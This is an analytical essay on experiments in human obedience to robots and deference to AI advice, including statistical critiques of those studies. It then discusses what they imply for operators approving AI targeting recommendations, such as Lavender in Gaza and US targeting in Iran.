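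The participants' only clue that the advice was random was how often the robot disagreed with them. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and a good machine 90 per cent, they should disagree on about four of the 12 destinations. Six disagreements are more than that, but a good machine would produce six or more about one time in six. Participants also could not tell whether they or the robot were guessing. Holbrook and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in calling them "dramatically disposed to overtrust". Participants assumed that a machine presented as a partner in a university experiment was of some use, and nothing they saw contradicted this.

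### When deference helps

Whether it is wise to switch depends on how good the machine is. Suppose a person's first answer is right with probability p, the machine is independently right with probability q, and the person switches with probability r whenever they disagree. With only two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. The person can end up with the right answer in three ways:

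- Both are right, which has probability pq.
- The person is right, the machine is wrong, and the person holds firm: p(1 − q)(1 − r).
- The person is wrong, the machine is right, and the person switches: (1 − p)qr.

Final accuracy is pq + p(1 − q)(1 − r) + (1 − p)qr, which simplifies to p + r(q − p).

Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and switches to the machine's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements. With a random machine (q = 0.5), the three terms are 0.35, 0.14 and 0.09, so final accuracy is 0.58, which is 12 points lower than the person's accuracy alone. With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, the terms are 0.63, 0.028 and 0.162, and final accuracy rises to 0.82, 12 points higher than the person's accuracy alone.

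The short form of the formula shows that deference helps only when q is greater than p, and that r determines the size of the gain or loss. This result doesn't require the person's and the machine's errors to be independent. If they tend to fail on the same images, they disagree less often, but the difference between the rates of helpful and harmful disagreements is still q − p.

The example gives 58 per cent for a random machine, while the students in Holbrook's first experiment scored 53.8 per cent. The formula covers all destinations, but the published figure covers only those where the robot disagreed. For disagreements with a random machine, the formula becomes p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. With the students' own numbers, this gives 46 per cent, so they did better than the formula predicts.

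They did better because they switched selectively. The published figures imply that students dropped about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, whereas the simple formula assumes equal rates. Because the rates differ, a machine that was right about 66 per cent of the time would have left the students' accuracy unchanged, although they were right 72 per cent of the time on their own.

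The online results are harder to explain. The formula predicts 45 per cent accuracy after a disagreement, and selective switching should have raised this, but the published figure is 41.3. Together, the percentages imply that people dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, but the paper's statistical model indicates the opposite. Both could be true if attentive participants were more accurate and more willing to listen to the robot than careless ones. Otherwise, one of the figures may be wrong, but in either case random advice made participants much less accurate.

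Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to an AI system's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, had just struggled to remember which symbol had flashed past, and many felt unsure. People who think they can judge a claim for themselves may have a much lower r, and they lose accuracy when they ignore a good machine.

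### Is that aircraft one of ours?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by looking at features such as the shape of its wings and tail, so they could see at least some of the evidence themselves.

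After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could keep or change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description.

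People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so people changed their answer after at most about 46 per cent of contradictions, fewer than in Holbrook's experiments. They switched most often for the human when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

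Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. On a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, the predicted chance of changing was 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

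Switches to right and wrong answers count equally in the curve, so it shows who listens to an AI but not who trusts it too much. Most participants also had almost no accuracy to lose by switching. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than guessing would give. By the formula above, someone who is right 53 per cent of the time loses between one and two percentage points of accuracy by following random advice at this rate.

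Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched in 14 per cent of rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23 per cent. The text of the paper also gives rates about half as high, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched much less than the civilians.

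The cadets treated human and AI advisers almost alike. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested as when told that testing was still under way. This was sensible given what they knew, although what they were told about testing was unrelated to the quality of the advice.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues report that in these rounds cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and civilians in 9.0 per cent, while both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias (relying too much on a machine) but just as prone to algorithm aversion (rejecting its good advice).

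These percentages probably have the wrong denominator. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals are close to the expected number of rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds had AI advice, which should give about 1,560. The reported total is 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is about 524 and the reported total is 516. Counting only contradictions should give totals about half as large.

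The counts therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. This makes the 45 per cent figure nearly meaningless as a measure of algorithm aversion.

The difference in automation bias holds despite this problem. In a separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model predicted that cadets would switch to the wrong answer in 8 per cent of rounds and civilians in 18 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 and 15 to 21 per cent, do not overlap.

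Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has a good reason to ignore an adviser who gets it wrong. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill too roughly to rule this explanation out. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before chatbots made AI familiar.

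A better test of the training would compare cadets before and after it. Kahn and colleagues also want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. That would fill a large gap, because the four soldiers in Camacho's small pilot study are the only experienced military personnel in any of the experiments described so far.

### Advice without a right answer

An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, but people may disagree about whether to attack it. Researchers connected with the Royal Military Academy of Belgium studied this kind of decision in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023). They had 31 of the academy's cadets play drone operators looking at a simplified radar screen.

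The screen showed a grid of 2,500 squares. One hundred grey squares each stood for a group of ten allies, and in two-thirds of the trials a white square marked an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, it would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy, but would probably also hit any allies separated from it by fewer than five empty squares. If one group of ten was in danger and a hit would kill all of them, attacking would kill fewer allies on average only when the chance of hitting the group was below half.

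In that version, cadets worked without help, with information about enemies and risks, or with a recommendation. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators, this time with no AI, an aggressive AI or a conservative one. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced whether they attacked.

The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Unlike in Milgram's laboratory, nobody had given them an order or agreed to take the blame.

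The researchers also measured indirectly how much control the cadets felt. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its result when they act deliberately, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of control. By this measure, the cadets felt more in control in the morally difficult trials than in the others. This is compatible with their reports about responsibility, because the control result compares difficult trials with easy ones, while the responsibility result compares working with an AI and working alone. Operators may feel strongly that they pressed the button and still think the decision was only partly theirs.

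The Belgian study had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether an officer's advice would have had the same effect. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) compared robot and human advisers in *Robots in the moral loop*, and gave people far longer to get used to them. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant that helped them check targets and analyse threats. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

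The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living, with about six million deaths, to the reverse, with about four million. After each cadet made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. After the second choice, the assistant gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died, and the cadets chose a third time.

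The first piece of advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 with the human (48 per cent). Groups this small are compatible with a difference of about 25 points either way. Both assistants gave their advice in writing, so the robot did not have to match the influence of a human's presence when the cadets decided.

Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 ended with their original choice. Such rapid reversals suggest that the advice had not settled the matter for them. Some may have reconsidered the problem each time, while others may have assumed that being asked again meant they should give a new answer. Tossell and colleagues could have estimated this second effect with a group that made all three choices without advice.

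## Why machine orders work in some experiments and not in others

People gave electric shocks and embarrassed themselves about as readily for a machine as for a human. When the work was tedious, or when a coach kept urging them to practise, they obeyed a human for longer. The table lists the experiments that compared the two, with a dash where the published summaries give no sample size.

| Study | Task | Sample | Under a human | Under a machine |
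|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Shocks up to 150 volts | 40 | 90% obeyed fully | 90% |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | 18 embarrassing tasks | 60 | 14.4 tasks done | 14.3 |
| Menne | Eight embarrassing orders | – | 77% obeyed fully | 76% |
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files | About 27 | 86% stayed to the end | 46% |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | – | 75% obeyed | 63% |
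| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, civilians | Extra radar practice | 60 | 1,292 seconds | 574 to 588 |
| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, cadets | Extra radar practice | 91 | 1,656 seconds | 469 to 685 |

Psychologists have several theories of why people obeyed Milgram's experimenter, and these can also be applied to robots. The theory that people are reluctant to defy someone to their face fits these results best. But people may have obeyed the robot and the professor equally in the shock experiment more because the procedure was short than because robots and professors are equally hard to disobey.

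### Handing over responsibility

Milgram's explanation was that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state," in which they stop directing their own actions and see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They may still be distressed by the harm they do, but they no longer feel fully responsible for it.

In the experiments, robots were at a greater disadvantage to humans when they ordered people to rename files than when they ordered them to hurt someone. This is the opposite of what we would expect. A robot ought to be worse than a human at producing this state, because nobody can hold it to account, and that should matter most when an order hurts someone, since that is when people most want to shed responsibility.

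Supporters of the theory could answer that participants passed responsibility to the scientists who had set up the robot, or to the robot itself. In the Belgian drone experiment, cadets felt less responsible when they worked with an AI system than when they worked alone. This could explain why participants obeyed the robot as often as the human in the shock experiment, but not why people obeyed a robot less when the work was merely dull.

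Researchers also dispute whether the agentic state exists. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, had 40 male students give shocks to an animated learner. The students read out four possible answers to each question and stressed the correct one more than a control group of 20 did when reading the same words with no learner present. The students were apparently trying to save the learner from the next shock.

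Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues think this refutes the idea of the agentic state, which they understand as losing sight of what one's actions do to the victim. Their result counts against that version, but a participant can pity the learner, give him hints and still think the experimenter is responsible for what happens.

Asking people about responsibility is a more direct test. After Milgram's experiments, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski still defend Milgram's theory, arguing that people who have had time to blame themselves may not remember how they felt while pressing the switches.

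Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, told people to put live beetles into an electric coffee grinder. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. 22 of 23 people complied when the experimenter only gave the instruction, and 7 of 22 complied when he also reminded them that the decision was theirs. In a second experiment, people who complied reported more control and responsibility after supposedly killing beetles, whereas an agentic state should have given them less.

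In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, however, Le and Caspar cite experiments in which people felt less responsible for hurting someone under orders than for doing so by choice. Götz and colleagues' finding can also be true, because they compared a harmful instruction with harmless ones, such as grinding coffee beans. An order may reduce people's sense of responsibility for killing a beetle and still leave them feeling more responsible than they would for grinding coffee.

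The beetle experiment also suggests that a robot's inability to accept responsibility may reduce obedience only slightly. Whenever someone refused, the experimenter replied that the responsibility was his own. The published counts imply that 15 of the 17 people who heard this after being reminded of their free choice still refused.

### Believing in the research

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants kept their own judgement, and that those who obeyed did so because they believed in the research. In their theory of engaged followership, participants hear the experimenter urging them on and the learner begging them to stop, and they side with the one they identify with more.

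Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, base part of their case on Milgram's prods. (A different Haslam co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*.) Only the fourth prod, that the teacher has no other choice, is plainly an order, and participants nearly always refused when they heard it. It also worked worst in a study that gave different prods to different participants. That study matters because Milgram's participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the other three, so their refusals might only show how determined they were.

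Grzyb and Dolinski object that participants in this study took part online and were not asked to hurt anyone. They also argue that people can hear a polite request from someone in charge as a command. For example, a manager who asks whether you could finish something today is in effect telling you to finish it.

Humans got more obedience than machines even without Milgram's fourth prod, which tells participants they have no choice. The Manitoba researchers left it out, and the radar coaches said nothing stronger than that more practice was "absolutely essential", a phrase from his third prod. These experiments show that humans are better than machines at urging people to continue, but they didn't test how people would react to a robot that told them they had no choice.

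Engaged followership makes different predictions about robots depending on what participants identify with. If they identify with the experimenter personally, they should obey a robot less than a human in every task, because they have little in common with a robot. If they identify with science, they should obey both equally in every task, because both represent the same research. Neither version predicts equal obedience in one task and a large difference in another.

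The theory explains the file-renaming results especially poorly, because that task has no learner. With nobody pleading for them to stop, participants should need little loyalty to the experimenter to continue, so the robot's disadvantage should have been smaller than in the shock experiment.

Evidence that identification leads to obedience is also weak. Haslam, Reicher and Millard restaged Milgram's procedure with 14 professional actors, each playing a character who had volunteered for the study. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. But the researchers measured identification afterwards, so obeying the experimenter may have led the actors to identify with him.

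In experiments with real shocks, Le and Caspar found that people who identified strongly with the experimenter refused harmful orders about as often as those who did not. They compared only a high and a low group, which is a crude test for a gradual relationship, but they also cite several earlier experiments that found none. The Polish finding that people obeyed as much for marketing research as for science is another problem for the theory.

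In the virtual-reality experiment, students who identified more with science felt less stress, but they also hesitated longer before giving shocks and did more to help the learner. Identifying with science evidently does not have to turn people against the learner.

### Refusing someone to their face

Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler argued in 2024 that this dread explains much of their obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski report supporting evidence from Milgram's experiments. On average, 55 per cent of participants went to the end in conditions where stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11 per cent in conditions where it did not.

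That comparison can't isolate the effect of dread, because removing the need for a clash usually changes something else. When Milgram let teachers choose the shock level, for example, they could keep it low without defying anyone, but they also had no orders to raise it.

If the theory is right, people should find it easier to refuse a robot than a human, because a robot cannot be offended. A human should get little more obedience than a robot while people are content to continue, but much more once they want to stop and have to say so to someone who keeps insisting.

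The radar experiments fit this explanation well. Participants practised for about nine minutes before first asking to stop, with no significant difference between human and robot coaches. The coaches' results differed only afterwards, when participants had to act against the coach's advice. If participants had believed more strongly in what the human coach was doing, or enjoyed working with her more, they would probably have practised longer for her before asking to stop.

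The file-renaming results also fit this explanation. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports that the Manitoba participants protested against the robot more often, and sooner, than against the man. The tie between the two Glorias fits as well, because neither pressed participants hard enough for refusing her to take much courage.

The shock experiment is harder to explain, since refusing a professor three metres away should be more uncomfortable than refusing a robot. But few participants may have come close to openly refusing. In the same laboratory's 2025 study, at least half of the people who only tested the learner needed no prod from the professor. If the participants who took orders from the robot were just as willing, discomfort about refusing could have had little effect on the result.

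Another possibility is that people stayed quiet because they already dreaded a clash. If so, participants with a robot should have objected more often, and needed more prods, than those with a professor.

Personality could provide another test, because agreeable and anxious people tend to avoid conflict. Neither trait predicted how long people practised for a robot, and the radar researchers suggested after their first experiment that people may not feel their usual wish for harmony with robots. However, they calculated these correlations only for people with robot coaches, so it is unknown whether the traits mattered more with a human coach.

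### Treating machines as people

People may also obey machines out of social habit. The 1994 paper *Computers are social actors*, by Clifford Nass and two colleagues, gave its name to the idea that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers are not people.

On this view, a machine should get roughly as much obedience as a human, particularly if it talks, gestures or looks like one. Women felt equally ashamed in front of the human and the animated Gloria, which supports this view. However, people obeyed humans more than machines in dull tasks, which does not fit unless machines trigger social rules only weakly. That is plausible, but a theory that allows any strength of response would fit almost any obedience rate.

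A human-like appearance has not made machines more persuasive in the obedience experiments. In Manitoba, a talking server did about as well as a small humanoid. In another experiment, cadets did not practise longer for the humanoid robots than for a modified vacuum cleaner. McClurg cites several other studies in which making a robot look more human had no significant effect on compliance.

A robot's behaviour may affect obedience more than its looks do. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites an experiment in which people followed a robot's suggestions more often when it used gaze, gestures and physical closeness than when it used only its voice. In another, people complied more when the robot's manner matched the seriousness of the task. Neither experiment involved harmful or improper orders, so the effect might not extend to such orders.

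A robot's height may also matter, because tall people tend to seem more authoritative. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested whether this also applies to a robotic service table. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credits. The table then drove in with a tablet that invited them to answer 300 questions. The table was 95 centimetres tall for half of the students and 132 centimetres tall for the other half.

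Students with the short table answered an average of 133 questions, while those with the tall one answered 81. The students with the short table also felt less uncomfortable. Faber and colleagues conclude that height can have opposite effects for robots and people, perhaps because a small robot seems cute.

The evidence for this is borderline. The reported p-value is 0.05, but the published test statistic gives about 0.052, just above the usual threshold for significance. The study also had no human comparison, and the students had no reason to think the table had any authority. People may do a favour for a cute robot without taking its orders seriously.

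Earlier findings on height were mixed. Faber and colleagues review research in which people preferred talking to shorter robots and felt safer with them. But in an experiment with telepresence robots, which let a distant person speak through a screen on wheels, the operator had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant. Height may give a robot authority mainly when the robot represents a particular person. This would fit the finding that cadets did not practice more for the six-foot Baxter than for the small robots.

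### Obeying the people behind the machine

The idea that participants are really obeying the organisers explains why they obeyed humans and machines about equally when told to give shocks or do embarrassing tasks. It doesn't explain why obedience to the man and the robot differed in the Manitoba experiment, since both represented the same laboratory.

The results fit better with a narrower explanation, that people obey a robot more readily when it passes on the researchers' instructions than when it contradicts them. In the shock experiment, the generator and the instructions made it clear that the researchers wanted a stronger shock after every mistake, and the robot only passed this on. In the Manitoba experiment, the researchers had told people they could stop once they felt they had given enough data, so a robot that demanded more contradicted the researchers. Participants may have assumed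 that a man in a lab coat could change the researchers' instructions but a robot could not.

Milgram's results make it plausible that obedience depends on whether the experimenter has put the machine in charge, because his participants obeyed an ordinary man far more often when the experimenter had given him that role. But the radar experiments suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The experimenter introduced human and robot coaches in the same way and told participants to practise until they felt ready. Both kinds of coach had equally little right to overrule that instruction, yet participants gave in to the human for much longer.

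A 2021 experiment suggests that putting a robot in charge can even weaken its influence. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had the humanoid robot Pepper help 32 volunteers with simple tasks, such as remembering items in order. According to U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Pepper was the experimenter for some of the volunteers, who dealt with no one else. For the others, Saunderson was the experimenter, and Pepper was there to help. It offered rewards for correct answers in one round and penalties for wrong ones in another.

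Pepper generally persuaded people less when it was in charge. Saunderson told U of T Engineering that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by one. Men seemed particularly unwilling to listen to Pepper in this role.

However, when Pepper was a helper, a human experimenter had introduced it, and participants could assume he trusted it. They may have listened to Pepper because of his backing rather than because it behaved like an equal. Adding a group in which he introduced Pepper as the one in charge would separate these explanations. The experiment also had no human in Pepper's place, so it can't show that robots lose more by taking charge than people do. And because Pepper was trying to persuade people doing a memory task, the result concerns deference to its judgement more than obedience.

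In other experiments, authority increased a robot's influence. McClurg cites one in which people were more likely to comply with a robot when it seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. In another, people worked in a team with a human and a robot, and were influenced more by whichever had authority. A robot's standing therefore seems to depend on how people learn about its role, and perhaps on whether they accept that it should have one.

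### How much of the pattern is real?

Whether an experiment shows that people obey a human more than a robot can depend on how the researchers measure obedience. The first radar experiment showed a gap only because the researchers measured how long people continued. If they had instead counted as obedient everyone who examined at least one more image after asking to stop, they would have reported 95 per cent obedience with a robot coach (38 of 40 civilians) and 100 per cent with the human coach (all 20), and might have concluded that the two had about equal authority.

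In the Polish shock study, nearly everyone obeyed fully, so any tendency to obey a robot less than a person would have been hard to detect. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the number of people who obey for each one who does not.

In the Polish file-renaming experiment, the odds of obedience were 3 to 1 for the human and about 1.7 to 1 for the robot, a ratio of 1.76. In the Polish shock experiment, the professor's odds were 9 to 1. The same relative disadvantage would have given the robot odds of 9/1.76, or about 5.1 to 1, meaning that 84 per cent of people would obey it. At that rate, a group of 20 would include at least 18 obedient people about a third of the time. The tie in the shock experiment is therefore compatible with the same underlying disadvantage as the gap in the file-renaming experiment.

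The Manitoba gap is harder to reconcile with the shock result, but even these two results do not clearly conflict. In Manitoba, the odds of a person obeying were about seven times as high with the man as with the robot. If the ratio were the same in the shock experiment, only 56 per cent of people would obey the robot, and a group of 20 would almost never include 18 who did. But Manitoba had so few participants that the true ratio there could have been anywhere from about 1.1 to 45.

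Small samples can't explain the contrast between the radar coaches and the two Glorias. The human coach's advantage over each robot was about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ) among civilians and at least 1.8 among cadets. For Gloria, the data make it unlikely that the human's advantage was much more than half a standard deviation.

Gloria appeared on a screen, but that doesn't seem to be the reason either. Half of the civilians saw their radar coach on live video, and the researchers found no significant reduction in the human's advantage, although each combination of coach and setting had only ten people. The radar coaches and Gloria differed much more clearly in how hard they pressed people who wanted to stop.

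This makes fear of confrontation the most promising explanation for why humans get more obedience than machines. It is still an inference from experiments that differed in many other ways, including their tasks and participants.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations against each other with the radar task, because it has produced a large human advantage and almost everyone can continue for longer. Each participant would have a human or robot coach on live video, who would encourage them at fixed times to go on. Half would have to tell the coach they wanted to stop. The others could press a key that closed the video link and started the next part of the experiment, so they would not face the coach's reaction.

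The organiser would also tell half the participants in each group that the coach decides how long they practise, and tell the other half to decide for themselves. The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | When people can leave without a clash | When the organiser puts the coach in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | Little change | People obey both coaches more, as they feel less responsible for the decision |
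| Engaged followership | Little change | Little change, unless people identify more with the coach |
| Dread of confrontation | The human loses most of the advantage | Little change |
| Computers as social actors | People obey both coaches less | People obey both coaches more |
| Delegated authority | Little change | The robot gains most |

The experiment would not have to be large. Suppose the human coach's advantage is one standard deviation, which is less than in the earlier radar experiments, and disappears when people can leave quietly. With 128 people, 32 in each of the four combinations of coach and exit, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting that change. They could also divide each group by the organiser's instructions without adding people.

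Another group should have a coach who never urges anyone to continue, because some people may comply without being urged. In the beetle experiment, nearly a third of people complied even when the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse.

Radar practice hurts nobody, so it is a poor test of whether people obey in order to shed responsibility. Researchers could test this by using the same design with Caspar's real but mild shocks. Before revealing the experiment's purpose, they should ask participants how responsible they felt and for whose sake they had continued.

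## What the experiments imply for operators told to act on AI targeting recommendations

None of the experiments described so far tested how a serving officer responds to a real AI targeting recommendation, which names a person, object or place as a possible target for attack. Anyone who applies the results to war has to argue by analogy. The usual argument is that people obey machines that a human authority has put in charge, that operators who approve AI recommendations are in the same position, and that their approval is therefore a weak check on the machine.

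The conclusion may well be right, but the robot experiments are not the best support for it. Operators take their orders from human commanders, and the machine supplies a recommendation they may not have the time or information to check. Research on obedience to humans and on deference to machines is therefore more relevant than research on obedience to robots.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of an operator's work concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army had relied on it almost completely in the first weeks.

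By the officers' account, humans had delegated considerable authority to the machine. According to Ynetnews, the army approved Lavender for wide use after the intelligence unit checked a random sample of its results and concluded that it was 90 per cent accurate. Abraham reports that officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone.

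TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes an officer who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. He did this dozens of times a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one. According to a public explanation from June 2024, quoted in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), an authorised officer also had to approve the analysts' findings.

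Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what they did in the first weeks and the IDF described what its rules require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds them partly consistent and asks whether anyone vets a target after the machine's initial assessment and before it reaches the strike team. The British defence think tank RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

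An independent examination also needs good evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, Human Rights Watch described methods that could link people to an armed group because they shared a chat group with a member or kept changing their phone or address. People who have fled their homes also do these things. An analyst who checks a name against the same phone records may repeat the machine's mistake.

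### Later reporting from Gaza and Iran

In the documentary *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage, 24 unnamed Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel describe the war in Gaza, including the use of AI. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film offers no independent verification and that the film-makers did not ask the IDF to respond before its release. According to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*, the Guardian, which produced the film, says the team checked the testimony against leaked documents and interviewed more than 100 sources over three years, including senior commanders involved in authorising strikes.

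JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports the military's reply that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". This doesn't contradict the accounts officers gave in 2024, in which a person approved each target. The IDF's more serious objection is that the film's interviewees usually knew only the early stages of targeting. If planners, lawyers and commanders examined every target afterwards, a 20-second check was not the last one. But they could have caught a mistaken identity only if they re-examined the evidence that the person was a fighter, and not just the choice of bomb and the likely civilian deaths.

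The United States used similar tools in its war with Iran in 2026. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites sources who said that Anthropic's language model Claude had sifted intelligence to flag potential targets for commanders. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, moves such targets into a queue for military leaders to consider. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that humans make the lethal decisions.

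In February, a US strike hit an Iranian elementary school. Iranian state media said it killed at least 168 children, and some members of Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault. These reports don't establish that AI recommended the school as a target or that an operator approved it on a machine's advice, so the strike is not yet evidence about how well operators check recommendations.

The operator's task may also be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current systems and envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

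Whether operators must approve each attack or only monitor it would probably matter more than how the machine looks or talks. An operator whose approval is necessary can prevent an attack by doing nothing, while one who only monitors has to stop an attack that is already under way and that superiors expect to continue. Most of Milgram's participants did not stop the shocks, even while a man was shouting at them to stop.

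### Whom does the operator obey?

In the robot experiments, the machine told people what to do. The officers say Lavender marked people as suspects, while commanders gave the orders. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets", an officer told the reporters, according to Ynetnews.

An operator might therefore approve a doubtful recommendation out of obedience to a commander who wants more targets, or out of deference to the system's judgement.

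An operator may also want the strike to go ahead. One officer told the reporters that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Obedience experiments explain little about an operator who wants to strike, because their participants would rather stop.

The finding that people often obey robots less than humans is not very reassuring, because an operator also has a human superior, whose authority does not depend on whether anyone respects the machine.

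The argument would be stronger if it started from the premise that people will obey a superior who tells them to rely on a machine, and will defer to the machine when they can't easily check it. Milgram's experiments support the claim about obedience, and Holbrook's simulated drone strikes, in which people dropped their own answer after about 60 per cent of disagreements with a robot, support the claim about deference. But none of the experiments combined a commander's order with a machine's advice, so it is unclear whether the two pressures add up or whether one makes the other unnecessary.

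### How operators differ from participants

Most of the differences between an operator and a laboratory participant probably make approval more likely.

| Difference | Participants | Operators | Probable effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for refusal | None | Possibly discipline or a damaged career | Raises it |
| Rank | A stranger runs one session | A superior has lasting authority | Raises it |
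| Distance from the victim | Milgram's teachers heard protests | An analyst may see only a name and a file | Raises it |
| Repetition | One session | Dozens of targets a day | Probably raises it |
| Time pressure | Varies by experiment | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Raises it |
| Training | Usually none | Training in intelligence and the laws of war | Lowers deference but may raise obedience to superiors |
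| Accuracy of the machine | Random advice in Holbrook's experiments | 90 per cent in the reported sample | Raises it, with better reason |

The effect of penalties depends on what the operator refuses. Rejecting one name is part of the job, but refusing to use the system at all may count as disobeying an order. Repeatedly rejecting names while commanders demand more targets could come to feel like disobedience too. Operators can also object to a few recommendations and approve the rest, an option participants in the experiments did not have. This may make it easier both to resist and to go on taking part.

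An analyst is distanced from the harm both by not seeing the victim and by passing the target to someone else, who plans or carries out the strike. In Milgram's series, 93 per cent of participants continued to the end when another person pressed the shock switch. This comparison fits analysts better than drone crews, who may watch a target for hours and see what their missile does.

Repetition could also make operators more careful if they learn from their mistakes. For that, somebody has to tell them afterwards whom the strike killed. Holbrook's participants did not get this kind of feedback. The IDF told JNS that it had reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war, but such reviews improve operators' judgement only if the operators learn the results.

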